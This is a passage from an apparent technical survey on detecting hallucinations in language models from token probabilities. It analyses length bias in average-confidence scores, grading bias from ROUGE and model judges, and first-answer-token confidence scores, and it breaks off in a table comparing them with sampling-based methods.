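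The probability of the first generated token stayed nearly constant in the padding test, largely because the padding comes later in the response and can't affect it. Although stable, this score was a weak detector of hallucinations, with an AUROC of only 0.50 to 0.58 on the four sets of questions, depending on the model. The models reasoned before they answered, so their first generated token was not the first answer token.

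None of these studies varies the length of a name while holding its truth fixed. Braun and colleagues kept the answer fixed but added text before it. Zhou and colleagues compared positions within words but not within true and false names. Seo and colleagues explicitly make the claim about long names, but their example with the Harry Potter title is a single case. Vashurin and colleagues ran regressions on whole translations, summaries and solutions, where longer outputs usually contain more content as well as more tokens.

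A direct test could compare wrong answers that have the same first-token probability but different numbers of tokens in the name, and then do the same for right answers. The names would also need to be equally well known, since otherwise the test couldn't separate the effect of length from that of obscurity.

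## What does length bias do to a threshold and to AUROC?

A detector based on average confidence usually applies one threshold to every answer. If easily predicted later tokens raise the average, a long answer can pass with a much less certain first token than a short answer needs. This bias can raise or lower AUROC, depending on whether wrong answers are longer or shorter than right ones and whether the method that grades the answers is itself sensitive to length.

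### One threshold at several lengths

Suppose again that an answer has T tokens, the first with probability p₁ and each later one with probability c. The answer passes a threshold t if

p₁^(1/T) × c^((T−1)/T) ≥ t.

Raising both sides to the power T and rearranging gives the first-token probability that the answer needs:

p₁ ≥ t × (t/c)^(T−1).

Each continuation token multiplies the requirement by t/c, where t is the threshold and c is the probability of each continuation token. If c is greater than t, the requirement falls as the answer gets longer. With t = 0.82 and c = 0.98, each extra token lowers the requirement by about 16%.

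The table below also gives error rates for a hypothetical set of questions. At every answer length, the first-token probabilities of right answers are spread evenly between 0.40 and 1.00, and those of wrong answers between 0.10 and 0.70.

| Tokens in the answer | First-token probability needed to pass 0.82 | Right answers flagged | Wrong answers flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.82 | 70% | 100% |
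| 2 | 0.69 | 48% | 98% |
| 4 | 0.48 | 13% | 63% |
| 8 | 0.24 | 0% | 23% |

The threshold is too strict for short answers and too lenient for long ones, so the false alarms are mainly short right answers and the missed errors are mainly long wrong ones. In the running example, the detector would flag the one-token right answer, which averages 0.80, and accept the eight-token wrong answer, which averages 0.85. Yet the average ranks the imaginary answers equally well at every length, with an AUROC of 0.875.

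The Youden index gives a rough measure of how much length bias harms a threshold. *Impact of Methodological Assumptions and Covariates on the Cutoff Estimation* describes it as the oldest and most widely recognised way to choose a cut-off. It picks the cut-off with the highest sum of sensitivity (here, the share of wrong answers flagged) and specificity (the share of right answers accepted), which is also the one with the widest gap between the last two columns. For these answers, the gap can't exceed 50 percentage points at any length. A threshold of 0.82 gives a 50-point gap at two and four tokens, but only 30 points at one token and 23 at eight.

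A stricter threshold changes more slowly with length because t/c is closer to 1. The next table assumes that continuation tokens are certain and uses a threshold of 0.95, Huang and colleagues' cut-off for confident errors.

| Tokens in the answer | First-token probability needed to pass 0.95 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 |
| 5 | 0.77 |
| 10 | 0.60 |

A ten-token answer can therefore count as highly confident even if the model gave 40% of the probability to other first tokens.

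If the tokens after the first have probabilities below the threshold, longer answers need a higher first-token probability to pass. Suppose each later token has a probability of 0.75 and the threshold is 0.82. The first token then needs a probability of 0.90 in a two-token answer and 0.98 in a three-token answer. A four-token answer fails even if its first token has a probability of 1. A threshold tuned on answers that are only names could therefore flag many correct answers if a new prompt made the model reply in full sentences.

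Moving a detector to another subject can cause a similar problem. Suppose a developer tunes the threshold on questions whose answers have four tokens, then uses it on questions about places with eight-token names. The detector would flag 23% of the wrong answers instead of 63%, although the model's first tokens are as informative as before. On one-token answers, it would flag 70% of the right answers instead of 13%.

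This problem differs from the change in base rates between PopQA and TriviaQA because the share of errors that the detector catches also changes. Retuning the threshold for each domain helps if answers within a domain have similar lengths. If their lengths vary, a single threshold will still be too strict for some answers and too lenient for others, unless the developer sets one for each length.

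### Same-length and cross-length pairs

AUROC doesn't use a threshold, but it does compare answers of different lengths. Take a right and a wrong answer with T tokens each, and let S_r and S_w be their summed log-probabilities. Since T is positive,

S_r / T > S_w / T exactly when S_r > S_w.

The mean and the sum rank any two answers of equal length in the same order. So do the geometric mean and the sequence probability, because exponentiation preserves order. Dividing by length can therefore change AUROC only through pairs of right and wrong answers that differ in length.

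AUROC can be split accordingly. Let w be the share of right–wrong pairs whose answers have equal length, and let A_same and A_cross be the AUROC within same-length and cross-length pairs. Then

AUROC = w × A_same + (1 − w) × A_cross.

The first term is identical for the mean and the sum, so their AUROCs can differ by at most 1 − w. If the two answers have the same length in 90% of pairs, normalisation can change AUROC by at most 0.10.

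The running example shows how much the mix of lengths matters. Four right answers have a first-token confidence of 0.80, and four wrong ones have 0.30. Each answer has either one or eight tokens, with continuation tokens at 0.98. The right answers average 0.80 when short and 0.96 when long, and the wrong ones average 0.30 and 0.85. A wrong answer therefore ranks above a right one only when the wrong answer is long and the right one is short.

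| Eight-token answers | AUROC of the average, same-length pairs | AUROC of the average, cross-length pairs | AUROC of the average, all pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 4 right, 3 of 4 wrong | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.44 |
| 2 of 4 right, 2 of 4 wrong | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| 3 of 4 right, 1 of 4 wrong | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.94 |

When most of the wrong answers are long, the average does worse than guessing, even though it ranks every same-length pair correctly. The sequence probability gets an AUROC of 1.00 in all three rows because every right answer scores higher (0.80 or 0.69) than every wrong one (0.30 or 0.26).

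Length bias can also make the average look better than it is. Suppose the first token has probability 0.50 in every answer, right or wrong, and the probabilities contain no information about truth. The average is 0.50 for a one-token answer and 0.90 for an eight-token answer. A right and a wrong answer of the same length always tie, and ties count as half, so the AUROC over same-length pairs is 0.50. But if three of the four right answers are long and three of the four wrong ones are short, the AUROC over all pairs is 0.75. Reversing the lengths lowers it to 0.25. The sequence probability gives the opposite results, 0.25 and 0.75, because it falls with length.

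An AUROC of 0.75 obtained this way reflects a real relation between length and correctness in that collection, and a detector could use that relation. But the figure doesn't measure how well the model's probabilities separate true answers from false ones, and the advantage disappears on questions where length and correctness are related differently.

Medical statisticians have studied the same problem in diagnostic tests whose readings depend on something besides the disease. Janes, Longton and Pepe simulated a test in two groups of patients with different typical readings, then compared the results within each group with the pooled results. When the disease was more common in one group (83% against 36%), pooling biased the ROC curve, the plot whose area is the AUROC. When it was equally common in both, the pooled curve understated how well the test worked within each group. The second case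 resembles the middle row of the table, where the two lengths are equally common among right and wrong answers but the AUROC falls from 1.00 to 0.75.

*Adjusting for covariate effects on classification accuracy* (Janes and Pepe, 2009) proposed an adjusted ROC curve, which averages the curves for patients who share the same value of the covariate. A simple equivalent for language models would be to report the AUROC for pairs of answers of the same length alongside the usual AUROC. With long answers, few pairs may have exactly the same number of tokens, so researchers would have to group answers of similar length.

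### Evidence on normalisation and answer length

If most answers have similar lengths, the split implies that normalisation should make little difference. *Uncertainty Quantification for Multimodal Large Language Models with Incoherence-adjusted Semantic Volume* (2026) reports such a result for UMPIRE, a score for models that answer questions about images. On five datasets with short answers, length normalisation changed AUROC by at most 0.01. This is only loose support, because UMPIRE also measures how far several sampled answers differ in meaning, and that part may account for most of its performance.

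*Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods* found a larger effect across question answering, code completion and text written to fixed constraints. Length normalisation was harmful in nearly every setting. The exception was a test of whether uncertainty about questions on a passage rose as the researchers shuffled more of its words. That test measures sensitivity to damaged input, so it is less relevant to finding false answers.

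One possible reason for the harm is that wrong answers are often longer. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) tested Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B on three sets of factual questions, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge of correctness, and found that wrong answers tended to be longer and to vary more in length. When the prompt included five worked examples, length alone had a mean AUROC of 0.671 for Llama and 0.693 for Mistral. Perplexity, which ranks answers exactly as average confidence does, had a mean AUROC of 0.784 for Llama and 0.635 for Mistral, so length alone worked better than average confidence for Mistral.

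The difference between the models fits the split. Perplexity had a correlation of 0.841 with length for Llama, so longer answers got lower confidence, and −0.423 for Mistral, so longer answers got higher confidence. Since wrong answers tended to be longer, the length trend would help average confidence separate right answers from wrong ones with Llama and hinder it with Mistral. The Llama result also shows that average confidence doesn't always rise with length in question answering. But two models are too few to show that the length trend caused the difference in AUROC, and Mistral's token probabilities may simply be less informative.

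Length may predict hallucinations partly because of refusals. The judge marked each answer as correct, incorrect or a refusal, and the analysis counted refusals as hallucinations. Refusals often run to a sentence or two, while a correct answer might be a single name, so a detector could flag refusals by their length without detecting false statements.

For tasks other than short questions, the regressions by Vashurin and colleagues give an example of each direction. Longer arithmetic solutions were more often wrong, as in the first row of the table. Summary quality rose slightly with length, so the trend in average confidence probably improved the ranking of the summaries.

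### When the marks also depend on length

The examples so far assume that every answer is marked correctly. In practice, a program usually does the marking, and its mistakes can interact with the confidence score. Santilli and colleagues analysed this interaction mathematically, then tested eight uncertainty methods with seven measures of correctness, four question datasets and four models of about seven billion parameters each.

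Their analysis starts with mistakes that are unrelated to the confidence score. Let a be the share of answers marked right that really are right, and b the share of answers marked wrong that really are wrong. If the marker's mistakes are independent of the score among right answers and among wrong ones, their formula simplifies to

measured AUROC − 0.5 = (a + b − 1) × (true AUROC − 0.5).

If a and b are both 0.9, two detectors with true AUROCs of 0.80 and 0.70 would have measured AUROCs of 0.74 and 0.66. Their distances from 0.5 shrink by the same factor, so the better detector still ranks first as long as a + b is greater than 1. *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods* derives a related formula for marks that flip at random with probability p: measured AUROC = true AUROC × (1 − 2p) + p. At p = 0.1, this formula also gives 0.74 and 0.66.

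This reassurance fails if the mistakes and the score both depend on length. For example, there might be four answers: one short and right, one long and right, one short and wrong, and one long and wrong. Every answer again starts at 0.50, so neither the sum nor the average contains information about truth, and both have an AUROC of 0.50. If the marker wrongly rejects the long right answer because of its length, only the short right answer is still marked right.

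The sum scores this short answer above both long ones and level with the short wrong one, so the sum's AUROC rises to 0.83. The average scores it below both long answers, so the average's AUROC falls to 0.17. Both scores are useless, but a single biased mark has made the sum look good and the average look worse than guessing. More data wouldn't correct this, because every long right answer would have the same effect.

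Measures of word overlap tend to make this mistake. ROUGE-L finds the longest sequence of words that the answer and a reference share in the same order, allowing gaps. Its F1 version combines the share of the reference that the answer covers (recall) with the share of the answer that matches the reference (precision). If a one-word reference appears in an answer of n words, F1 is 2/(n + 1). When the reference is "Canberra", the answer "Canberra" scores 1, but "The capital of Australia is Canberra" scores 0.29, just below the cut-off of 0.3 that some studies use. At the stricter cut-off of 0.5, an answer to a question with a one-word reference can have at most three words and still pass.

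Santilli and colleagues asked the models for "a single brief but complete sentence", so correct answers often contained words that were missing from the reference. They had four people mark each of 450 answers from Qwen2.5-7B and measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Kappa between people and ROUGE-L F1 was 0.45 to 0.47 with a cut-off of 0.1, about 0.2 with a cut-off of 0.3, and zero with a cut-off of 0.5. Kappa between people and a prompted language-model judge was 0.80 to 0.85, close to the 0.83 to 0.86 between the people.

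They also calculated rank correlations between uncertainty scores, answer length and correctness marks. The table gives some of them. A positive value means that confidence rises with length or with marked correctness. We can tell this from the figure for sequence probability, which must fall with length. The first row uses length itself as the score. Semantic entropy groups sampled answers by meaning and measures how widely the model spreads its probability over the groups. A probe is a small classifier that learns to predict correctness from the model's internal activations.

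| Score | Correlation with length in tokens | Correlation with ROUGE-L F1 marks (cut-off 0.3) | Correlation with judge's marks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer length | 1.0 | −0.6 | 0.0 |
| Sequence probability | −0.9 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Average confidence | 0.3 | −0.2 | 0.2 |
| Mean token entropy | 0.1 | −0.1 | 0.2 |
| Semantic entropy, length-normalised | −0.3 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Probe trained on ROUGE-L marks | −0.7 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
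| Probe trained on judge's marks | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.4 |

Answer length alone was competitive with uncertainty methods under the overlap measures because those measures scored long answers as wrong. It also did well under measures that compare numerical representations of the text, such as BERTScore, whose scores had a correlation of −0.7 with length. The judge's scores had almost no correlation with length, and the length baselines ranked last when the judge's scores were used.

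Sequence probability lost most of its apparent advantage in the same way, while the correlation between average confidence and correctness went from negative to weakly positive. These figures cast some doubt on comparisons that use overlap marks, including the one where Nguyen and colleagues found that the sum beat the average. They don't show that the average is better, since correlations of 0.1 and 0.2 are both weak.

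Biased marks can affect the detector itself, as the probes show. The probe trained on ROUGE-L marks depended strongly on length, evidently because length helped it predict those marks. The probe trained on a judge's marks had no overall correlation with length and had the highest correlation with judged correctness in the table.

*The Illusion of Progress* lengthened Mistral's answers by repeating sentences, without changing the facts. On NQ-Open, a collection of real search questions, four repetitions raised AUROC under ROUGE from 0.852 to 0.964, so the detector appeared to improve.

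Other results in the same paper fit the explanation less well. Without worked examples in the prompt, perplexity had an AUROC of 0.852 on Mistral's NQ-Open answers under ROUGE but only 0.584 under the judge. If Mistral's confidence rises with answer length, as the negative correlation implies, ROUGE should have lowered perplexity's AUROC by rejecting long answers, yet the AUROC was higher under ROUGE. Either the correlation with length was different for those answers, or ROUGE favoured perplexity for some other reason.

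### How far to trust a model judge

Santilli and colleagues recommend language-model judges but advise researchers to check them against human judgments before using them on a new task. Their own check covered brief answers from one model, and the human judgments contained some noise. One pair of annotators had an agreement of only 0.60 on SimpleQA, a collection of short factual questions.

The near-zero correlation between the judge's marks and answer length is encouraging, but the judge's mistakes could still depend on length. If long answers were more often wrong, for example, a judge that too often marked them correct could produce marks that don't correlate with length. A direct check would compare the lengths of the answers on which the judge and the human annotators disagree.

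Santilli and colleagues also warn against using the same language model as the judge and as part of the detector. Its mistakes could then affect both the marks and the confidence scores, making the detector appear better than it is. Vocabulary or writing style might create a similar link between marks and scores even if the models are different. A judge also takes far more computation to run than a word-overlap program.

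Answer length doesn't always rank last when judges grade the answers. *The Illusion of Progress* found AUROCs of nearly 0.7 for it. *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods* compared 14 scores on question answering and averaged the results over several judges. Length was among the best three scores in 31% of the tests, compared with 38% for the summed log-probability and 12.5% for perplexity. By chance, a score would be in the top three about 21% of the time. The request for complete sentences may explain part of the contrast with Santilli and colleagues, because it makes length depend more on phrasing and less on how much the model elaborates.

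The same comparison shows that the choice of marker can easily make a method look better than it is. When the researchers picked the marker that suited perplexity best, perplexity ranked in the top three in 44% of the tests instead of 12.5%. Length rose from 31% to 56%.

Even a judge without systematic bias adds noise, because its verdicts can change with the prompt, the judging model or a second run. With one judge, the standard deviation of a measured AUROC reached 0.04, which gives a 95% interval of about ±0.08. Using four judges roughly halved the standard deviation, and using more than about ten brought little further gain. When detectors are scored against the same verdicts, their AUROCs may shift in the same direction, so the difference between two of them can be more reliable than either figure alone. But a single set of verdicts can also favour one detector by chance, so AUROC gaps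 of 0.01 or 0.02 between the sum and the average are weak evidence if they come from one judge.

Judges may also do worse outside short factual questions. The paper tested them on COLLIE, a set of writing tasks whose fixed constraints a program can check exactly. Only the largest judges, with a specially adapted prompt, produced a ranking of the uncertainty methods that correlated with the exact results. The others had trouble because a text can satisfy every constraint while meaning something completely different from the reference.

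## What does the first answer token measure?

The probability of the first answer token is the total probability of all answers that begin with it. In the Canberra example, the model gave "Can" a probability of 0.50. Of this, 0.36 goes to answers that begin with "Canberra", 0.04 to answers that begin with "Canber" but continue differently, and 0.10 to other answers that begin with "Can". A first-token score therefore measures the model's confidence in an opening, which several answers may share. For many short answers, this is close to its confidence in the whole answer.

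### One sum over many answers

*From Language Models over Tokens to Language Models over Characters* (2024) calls this total the prefix probability, a term that *Estimating Surprisal from the Speech Signal* (2026) also uses. For a first token v,

P(v | x) = Σ P(y | x), summed over every complete answer y that begins with v.

This follows from the chain rule. The probability of each answer in the sum has P(v | x) as its first factor, and the products of the remaining factors add up to 1 over all possible continuations.

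The sequence probability of 0.36 is a prefix probability too. It leaves out the token that ends the answer, so it covers "Canberra", "Canberra, Australia" and every other answer that begins with the full name. Each token added to the product narrows this set.

The first token's probability is the sum of the probabilities of all answers that begin with that token, even if they mean different things. "Henry Fielding" and "Henry James" both begin with "Henry", so a probability of 0.90 for "Henry" could mean 0.45 for each author. An answer with several spellings can also be split between first tokens. Suppose a model is asked which city has the Hermitage Museum, and it gives Saint Petersburg a total probability of 0.50, half through the first token "Saint" and half through "St". It gives Moscow 0.40, all through "Mos". Greedy decoding then produces "Moscow", with a first-token probability of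 0.40, although the model gave the correct answer a higher total probability.

Yeom, Sok and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination as Commitment Failure*, use a formula that covers both problems:

P(v | x) = Σ P(c | x) × P(v | c, x), summed over all answers c.

Here c is an answer regardless of its spelling, P(c | x) is the probability the model gives it, and P(v | c, x) is the share of that probability that goes to spellings beginning with v. For "St", the share is one half if c is Saint Petersburg and zero if c is Moscow. Yeom and colleagues assume that the model implicitly considers candidate answers before it writes. The formula holds without this assumption if P(c | x) is the total probability of all complete answers that mean c.

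To undo the splitting, they add up the probabilities of all the first tokens that can begin the correct answer. They build this list, usually 12 to 20 tokens, from the names the data set accepts, with variations in capitalization and leading spaces. In the Hermitage example, the total would be 0.50. The calculation requires the correct answer, so it is useful for research but can't serve as a detector.

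Even this total only approximates the probability of the correct answer, P(c | x). It is too low when the list misses some of the answer's spellings, and too high when rival answers start with a listed token. Yeom and colleagues prove that if the list covers a share γ of the correct answer's probability, and no rival answer has more than a share ε of its own probability on the listed tokens, the total lies between γ × P(c | x) and P(c | x) + ε × (1 − P(c | x)). For example, if the correct answer has probability 0.50, γ is 0.95 and ε is 0.10, the total lies between 0.475 and 0.55.

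### Three scores from one step

The correct answer isn't available at detection time, so a detector can use only the candidate probabilities. Let q₁ be the highest probability at the first answer token, q₂ the next highest, and so on. The simplest score is q₁, which under greedy decoding is also the probability of the token the model generates.

Seo and colleagues use the mean of the top n candidates:

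(q₁ + q₂ + … + q_n) / n.

Gabriel and Wang use entropy. They take the 100 most likely tokens, rescale their probabilities to sum to 1, calculate the entropy H, and define the score as

1 − H / ln 100.

This entropy score is 1 when one token has all the probability and 0 when all 100 tokens are equally likely. The table compares the three scores on invented distributions.

| Probabilities at the first answer token | Top probability | Mean of top 15 | Entropy score |
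|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 on one token | 1.00 | 0.067 | 1.00 |
| 0.50 on each of two tokens | 0.50 | 0.067 | 0.85 |
| 0.90 on one token, 0.10 evenly over 99 others | 0.90 | 0.061 | 0.83 |
| 0.50, 0.40 and 0.10 (the Canberra example) | 0.50 | 0.067 | 0.80 |
| 0.50 on one token, 0.50 evenly over 1,000 others | 0.50 | 0.034 | 0.84 |
| Equal on 15 tokens | 0.07 | 0.067 | 0.41 |

The entropy score can mislead, because it ranks an even split between two tokens (second row) above a distribution with a clear favourite (third row). The even split has an entropy of ln 2, or 0.69. Dividing by ln 100, or 4.61, gives 0.15, and subtracting that from 1 gives a score of 0.85. In the third row, the leading token contributes only 0.09 to the entropy, but the 99 unlikely tokens together contribute 0.69. The total is 0.78, so the score is 0.83.

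If the two tokens in the even split begin rival answers, at least one answer is wrong, and it is misleading to read a score of 0.85 as the probability of being correct. If the tokens are "Saint" and "St", a high score is appropriate. None of the three scores can distinguish these cases, because they do not account for what the tokens mean.

The third row is deliberately extreme. If the remaining 0.10 were on one other token instead of spread over 99, the entropy score would be 0.93. Real distributions often have a few likely tokens and a steep drop in probability after them, so such reversals may be uncommon. The scale is still easy to misread, because a distribution with ten equally likely tokens scores 0.50.

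Keeping only 100 candidates can also hide uncertainty. In the fifth row, the top 100 tokens hold only 0.55 of the probability. After rescaling, the leading token has 0.91, and the score is higher than in the Canberra example. If the top candidates hold almost all the probability, changing how many are kept mostly rescales the score and leaves the ranking unchanged, though it moves the threshold. With ten candidates, for example, the even split would score 0.70. Gabriel and Wang used 100 throughout and did not test other values.

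The mean of the top 15 token probabilities, by contrast, is their total divided by 15, so it can't exceed 0.067. It doesn't depend on how the total is divided among the tokens, so it is the same whether one token has all the probability or fifteen share it equally. The score therefore measures only how much probability falls outside the top 15.

Surprisingly, then, a mean over about 15 candidates correlated best with correctness when Seo and colleagues tested Llama 3 8B on Mintaka, a collection of factual questions written by crowd workers. They suggest that more candidates give more information about how the model's internal state relates to its vocabulary. The top candidates may also include several openings of the same answer, whose probabilities the mean combines. Or a large share of probability outside the top 15 may be a sign that the model hasn't learned the fact. The test doesn't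 separate these explanations, and one model and one data set are not enough to recommend 15 in general.

They chose n and the detector's threshold together by trying every n from 1 to 30 on training questions. The paper gives the range of thresholds as 0 to 0.1 in one place and 0 to 1 in another. The narrower range would favour large values of n, because a threshold of 0.1 on the top probability alone would flag very few answers. The choice of range doesn't affect the correlation's peak at n = 15, because computing a correlation requires no threshold.

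### Finding the first answer token

All three scores depend on using the right generation step. Gabriel and Wang skip any spaces, punctuation and set phrases such as "Answer:" at the start of the greedy answer, and take the next token as the first answer token. If no token qualifies, they use the first generated token. They make this easier by prompting the model to answer in as few words as possible, without explanation.

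The rule doesn't skip ordinary words. If the model replies "The capital of Australia is Sydney", the rule stops at "The", so the score comes from the opening phrase instead of the answer. Even when "The" is part of the answer, as in "The Beatles", the next token identifies the band.

Training affects how often this happens. Yeom and colleagues compared versions of Qwen3.5 with and without instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests. The tuned models mostly began short answers with the answer itself, though the two smallest sometimes began with "The". The untuned models tended to begin with a line break, and the 2B and 4B versions gave it a probability of 93% to 99%. A program that read the first generated token would record near-certainty about a line break, whereas Gabriel and Wang's rule would skip the line break.

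But instruction tuning doesn't guarantee an informative first token. *Diversifying RLVR Rollouts via First-Token Exploration* (2026) found that two recent tuned models, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3.6 27B, put 99.5% and 97.4% of their probability on the most likely first token. When the researchers made Gemma start with other tokens from its top 20, its accuracy hardly changed, so the first token evidently didn't commit it to an answer. An untuned model spread its probability more widely, and its accuracy fell from 70% with the most likely first token to 55% with the twentieth most likely.

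Researchers had already seen this problem in multiple-choice tests, where a program often compares the probabilities of "A", "B", "C" and "D" as the first token. *My Answer is C* (2024) found that this method heavily misrepresents the answers that instruction-tuned models go on to write. *Improving LLM First-Token Predictions in Multiple-Choice Question Answering via Output Prefilling* (Cappelletti, Poppi and colleagues, 2025) describes two ways it can fail. A reply may begin with a word that isn't an option, as in "I believe the answer is A", or with "A" used as an article, as in "A possible answer could be C".

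To fix this, they write the start of the model's reply, "Given the question and the possible options, my answer is:", and read the next token. This raised the average accuracy of each of eight models across 14 benchmarks by 1.8 to 25.9 percentage points. Gemma 2 9B gained the most. Its accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, rose from 33.9% to 72.1%, although an instruction in the prompt alone raised it to 70.2%. A fixed opening might also help with open questions, but these tests covered only questions with lettered options.

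If the model replies in a full sentence, the detector has to find the answer within it. Yeom and colleagues found that the step with the highest entropy, where the model's choice of token is most open, was a poor guide to the answer's position. They marked that position by hand in 500 full-sentence replies. The highest-entropy step matched it exactly in 20% of the replies and was within one step of it in 32%.

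*Two Pathways to Truthfulness* (2026) used GPT-4o to pick out the exact answer and reports an accuracy of 96.62% for these tokens. This is much more reliable, but it requires a second model, which removes some of the advantage of a score that needs almost no computation.

### Asking for one word

Seo and colleagues avoid this search by adding "You must answer in only one word" to the prompt and scoring the first token of the reply. In one example, they asked Llama 3 8B to explain *Breaking Dawn*, a novel in the Twilight series. With the ordinary prompt, the model tended to repeat the title. With the one-word prompt, the model's top candidate for the first token was "Tw", the first piece of "Twilight". The model can copy the title from the question, but it needs some knowledge of the book to name the series.

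They then counted the most likely first tokens for 2,152 requests of this kind.

| Most likely first token | Ordinary prompt | One-word prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Part of the subject's name | 1,819 (84.5%) | 261 (12.1%) |
| "The" | 383 (17.8%) | 5 (0.2%) |

The column labels here follow the paper's text. The paper's table has them the other way round, which would mean that the one-word prompt made the model repeat the subject far more often. The table's labels are probably swapped, because the text fits the argument and the *Breaking Dawn* example, and "the" would be a strange one-word answer. The text also wrongly gives 5 out of 2,152 as 0.02% instead of 0.2%. The counts for the ordinary prompt add up to more than 2,152, so the categories must overlap, presumably because some subjects have names that start with "The", such as "The Battle of Gettysburg".

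If this reading is right, the first token under the ordinary prompt usually came from the question. Seo and colleagues argue that such openings have inflated probabilities whether or not the model knows the subject. The one-word prompt removes most of these openings, but about one reply in eight would still begin with part of the subject's name.

They justify the prompt by comparing a language model to a search engine that matches a query against stored documents. The model scores each token by how well its internal state matches the token's vector, and they expect a strong match to indicate stored knowledge. Words needed only for grammar would interfere with this signal. The comparison is loose, though, because softmax makes the probabilities sum to 1 even when every match is weak.

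The one-word prompt also changes what the score measures. A user who asks for an explanation of *Breaking Dawn* wants several statements, and the probability of "Twilight" is only indirect evidence about whether those statements would be true. When the full answer is a single name, the one-word reply is much closer to it. The prompt may also help when candidate answers share a first name, if the model replies "Fielding" instead of "Henry Fielding".

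### When is the first token enough?

Even when the first answer token is located correctly, its probability leaves out the rest of the answer. This does no harm if, at every first-token probability, the later tokens' probabilities follow the same distribution in right answers as in wrong ones. In that case, they cannot improve on the best ranking from the first token's probability. But if they tend to be higher in right answers than in wrong answers with the same first-token probability, ignoring them loses evidence about which answers are right.

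A simple model makes the trade-off concrete. *Methods of determining optimal cut-point of diagnostic biomarkers*, a review of statistical methods for medical tests, gives the AUROC for scores that follow a normal distribution in each group. For right and wrong answers, it is

AUROC = Φ((μ_r − μ_w) / √(σ_r² + σ_w²)).

Here μ_r and μ_w are the mean scores of right and wrong answers, σ_r and σ_w are their standard deviations, and Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z.

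Suppose the first token's log-probability has a standard deviation of 1 in both right and wrong answers, and its mean is 1.5 higher in right answers. The first token alone then has an AUROC of Φ(1.5 / √2), or 0.86.

If every answer has three more tokens, whose log-probabilities vary independently with a standard deviation of 0.5 and have the same mean in both groups, the difference between the group means is still 1.5. But the variance of the summed log-probability rises from 1 to 1 + 3 × 0.25 = 1.75, so the AUROC falls to Φ(1.5 / √3.5), or 0.79. The average gives the same AUROC as the sum because all the answers have four tokens.

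If each later token also has a mean 0.4 higher in right answers, the difference between the groups grows to 1.5 + 3 × 0.4 = 2.7, and the AUROC rises to 0.93. The average matches the first token when each later token shifts by an amount d that satisfies

(1.5 + 3d) / √3.5 = 1.5 / √2,

which gives d = 0.16. A later token with this shift has an AUROC of only about 0.59 by itself. In this model, the later tokens can therefore be weak detectors individually and still make the average as good as the first token.

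Uninformative tokens do more harm when they vary more. With a standard deviation of 0.1 instead of 0.5, three of them would lower the AUROC only from 0.86 to 0.85. Ten tokens with a standard deviation of 0.5 would lower it to 0.71. Word endings that are almost certain in every answer should therefore do little harm when answers have equal length. Differences in length, which the model leaves out, can hurt the average even when the later tokens hardly vary.

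A detector could also give the later tokens less weight instead of ignoring them. *Combining Biomarkers to Improve Diagnostic Accuracy in Detecting Diseases With Group‐Tested Data* includes a formula for the AUROC of the best weighted sum of several normally distributed measurements. When the measurements are independent and each has the same variance in both groups, the best weight for each is proportional to the shift in its mean between the groups divided by its variance. The table applies this to the four-token answers.

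| Shift of each later token | AUROC, first token only | AUROC, plain average | AUROC, best weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.86 | 0.79 | 0.86 |
| 0.16 | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| 0.40 | 0.86 | 0.93 | 0.93 |

At a shift of 0.16, each later token should have about 43% of the first token's weight. At 0.40, the best weights are nearly equal, so a plain average works almost as well. A developer would have to estimate these weights from answers already marked right or wrong.

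Real log-probabilities aren't normally distributed, because they can't exceed zero and many lie very close to it. Later tokens may also vary together, in which case averaging cancels less of their noise. The model is useful for deciding what to measure, but its break-even figure of 0.59 is only a rough guide.

Snel and Oh's near-chance AUROC for later tokens in false passages would be below this figure and would favour the first token, but their passages came from longer responses based on documents. Yeom and colleagues studied full-sentence replies and found that the probability of the written token had an AUROC of 0.55 to 0.62 throughout the steps around the answer, with no peak at the answer's first token. *LLMs Know More Than They Show* (2024) trained classifiers on a model's internal activations and found that the last answer token worked better than the first. This suggests that some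 information about truth becomes available only after the first token. It doesn't show that the last token's probability is a better score, because activations at that token can reflect the whole answer.

Another kind of experiment changes the first token and checks whether the rest of the answer changes with it. *On the Tip of the Tongue* (2026), a study of first-token cueing, gave models the beginning of the correct answer to questions they had answered wrongly. With Llama 3.1 8B, the first token alone corrected more errors than all longer beginnings combined. Some of these corrections may be guesses, since a model told that the host city of the 1900 Olympics starts with "P" could guess Paris. But the models continued comparable incorrect openings less confidently than correct ones, so the researchers conclude that the cue does more than help the models guess.

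A different paper with the same main title, *On the Tip of the Tongue: Why LLMs Hallucinate Answers They Can Decode* (2026), intervened inside the models at the first step of failed answers. The models then produced the correct first token in 83% to 93% of these cases, but the full answer was correct in only 31% to 38%. In some cases, the correct first token could also begin the name of something else. The intervention acted only on the first step, so a method that also influenced later steps might do better.

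## Does the first token separate right from wrong answers better?

On short factual questions, confidence in the first answer token usually separates right answers from wrong ones fairly well, with an AUROC of about 0.7 to 0.9. It is less certain whether it does so better than average confidence. Gabriel and Wang, who make the main case for the first token, compared it with repeated sampling but not with average confidence.

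### The first token against ten samples

Gabriel and Wang tested Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B on the same 1,000 PopQA and 1,000 TriviaQA questions. They generated one greedy answer to each question and calculated the entropy score at its first answer token. They then sampled ten more answers and counted how many matched the greedy one, separately by first word, full text and meaning. To compare meaning, they used a separate model to group answers that implied each other. They also prompted each model to state its confidence as a number from 0 to 100. The table gives the AUROC of each score.

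| Questions | Model | Stated confidence | Agreement, first word | Agreement, full text | Agreement, meaning | First token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PopQA | Llama | 0.632 | 0.840 | 0.866 | 0.874 | 0.887 |
| PopQA | Mistral | 0.701 | 0.735 | 0.778 | 0.775 | 0.842 |
| PopQA | Qwen | 0.782 | 0.831 | 0.857 | 0.867 | 0.895 |
| TriviaQA | Llama | 0.614 | 0.752 | 0.769 | 0.778 | 0.794 |
| TriviaQA | Mistral | 0.696 | 0.632 | 0.718 | 0.724 | 0.727 |
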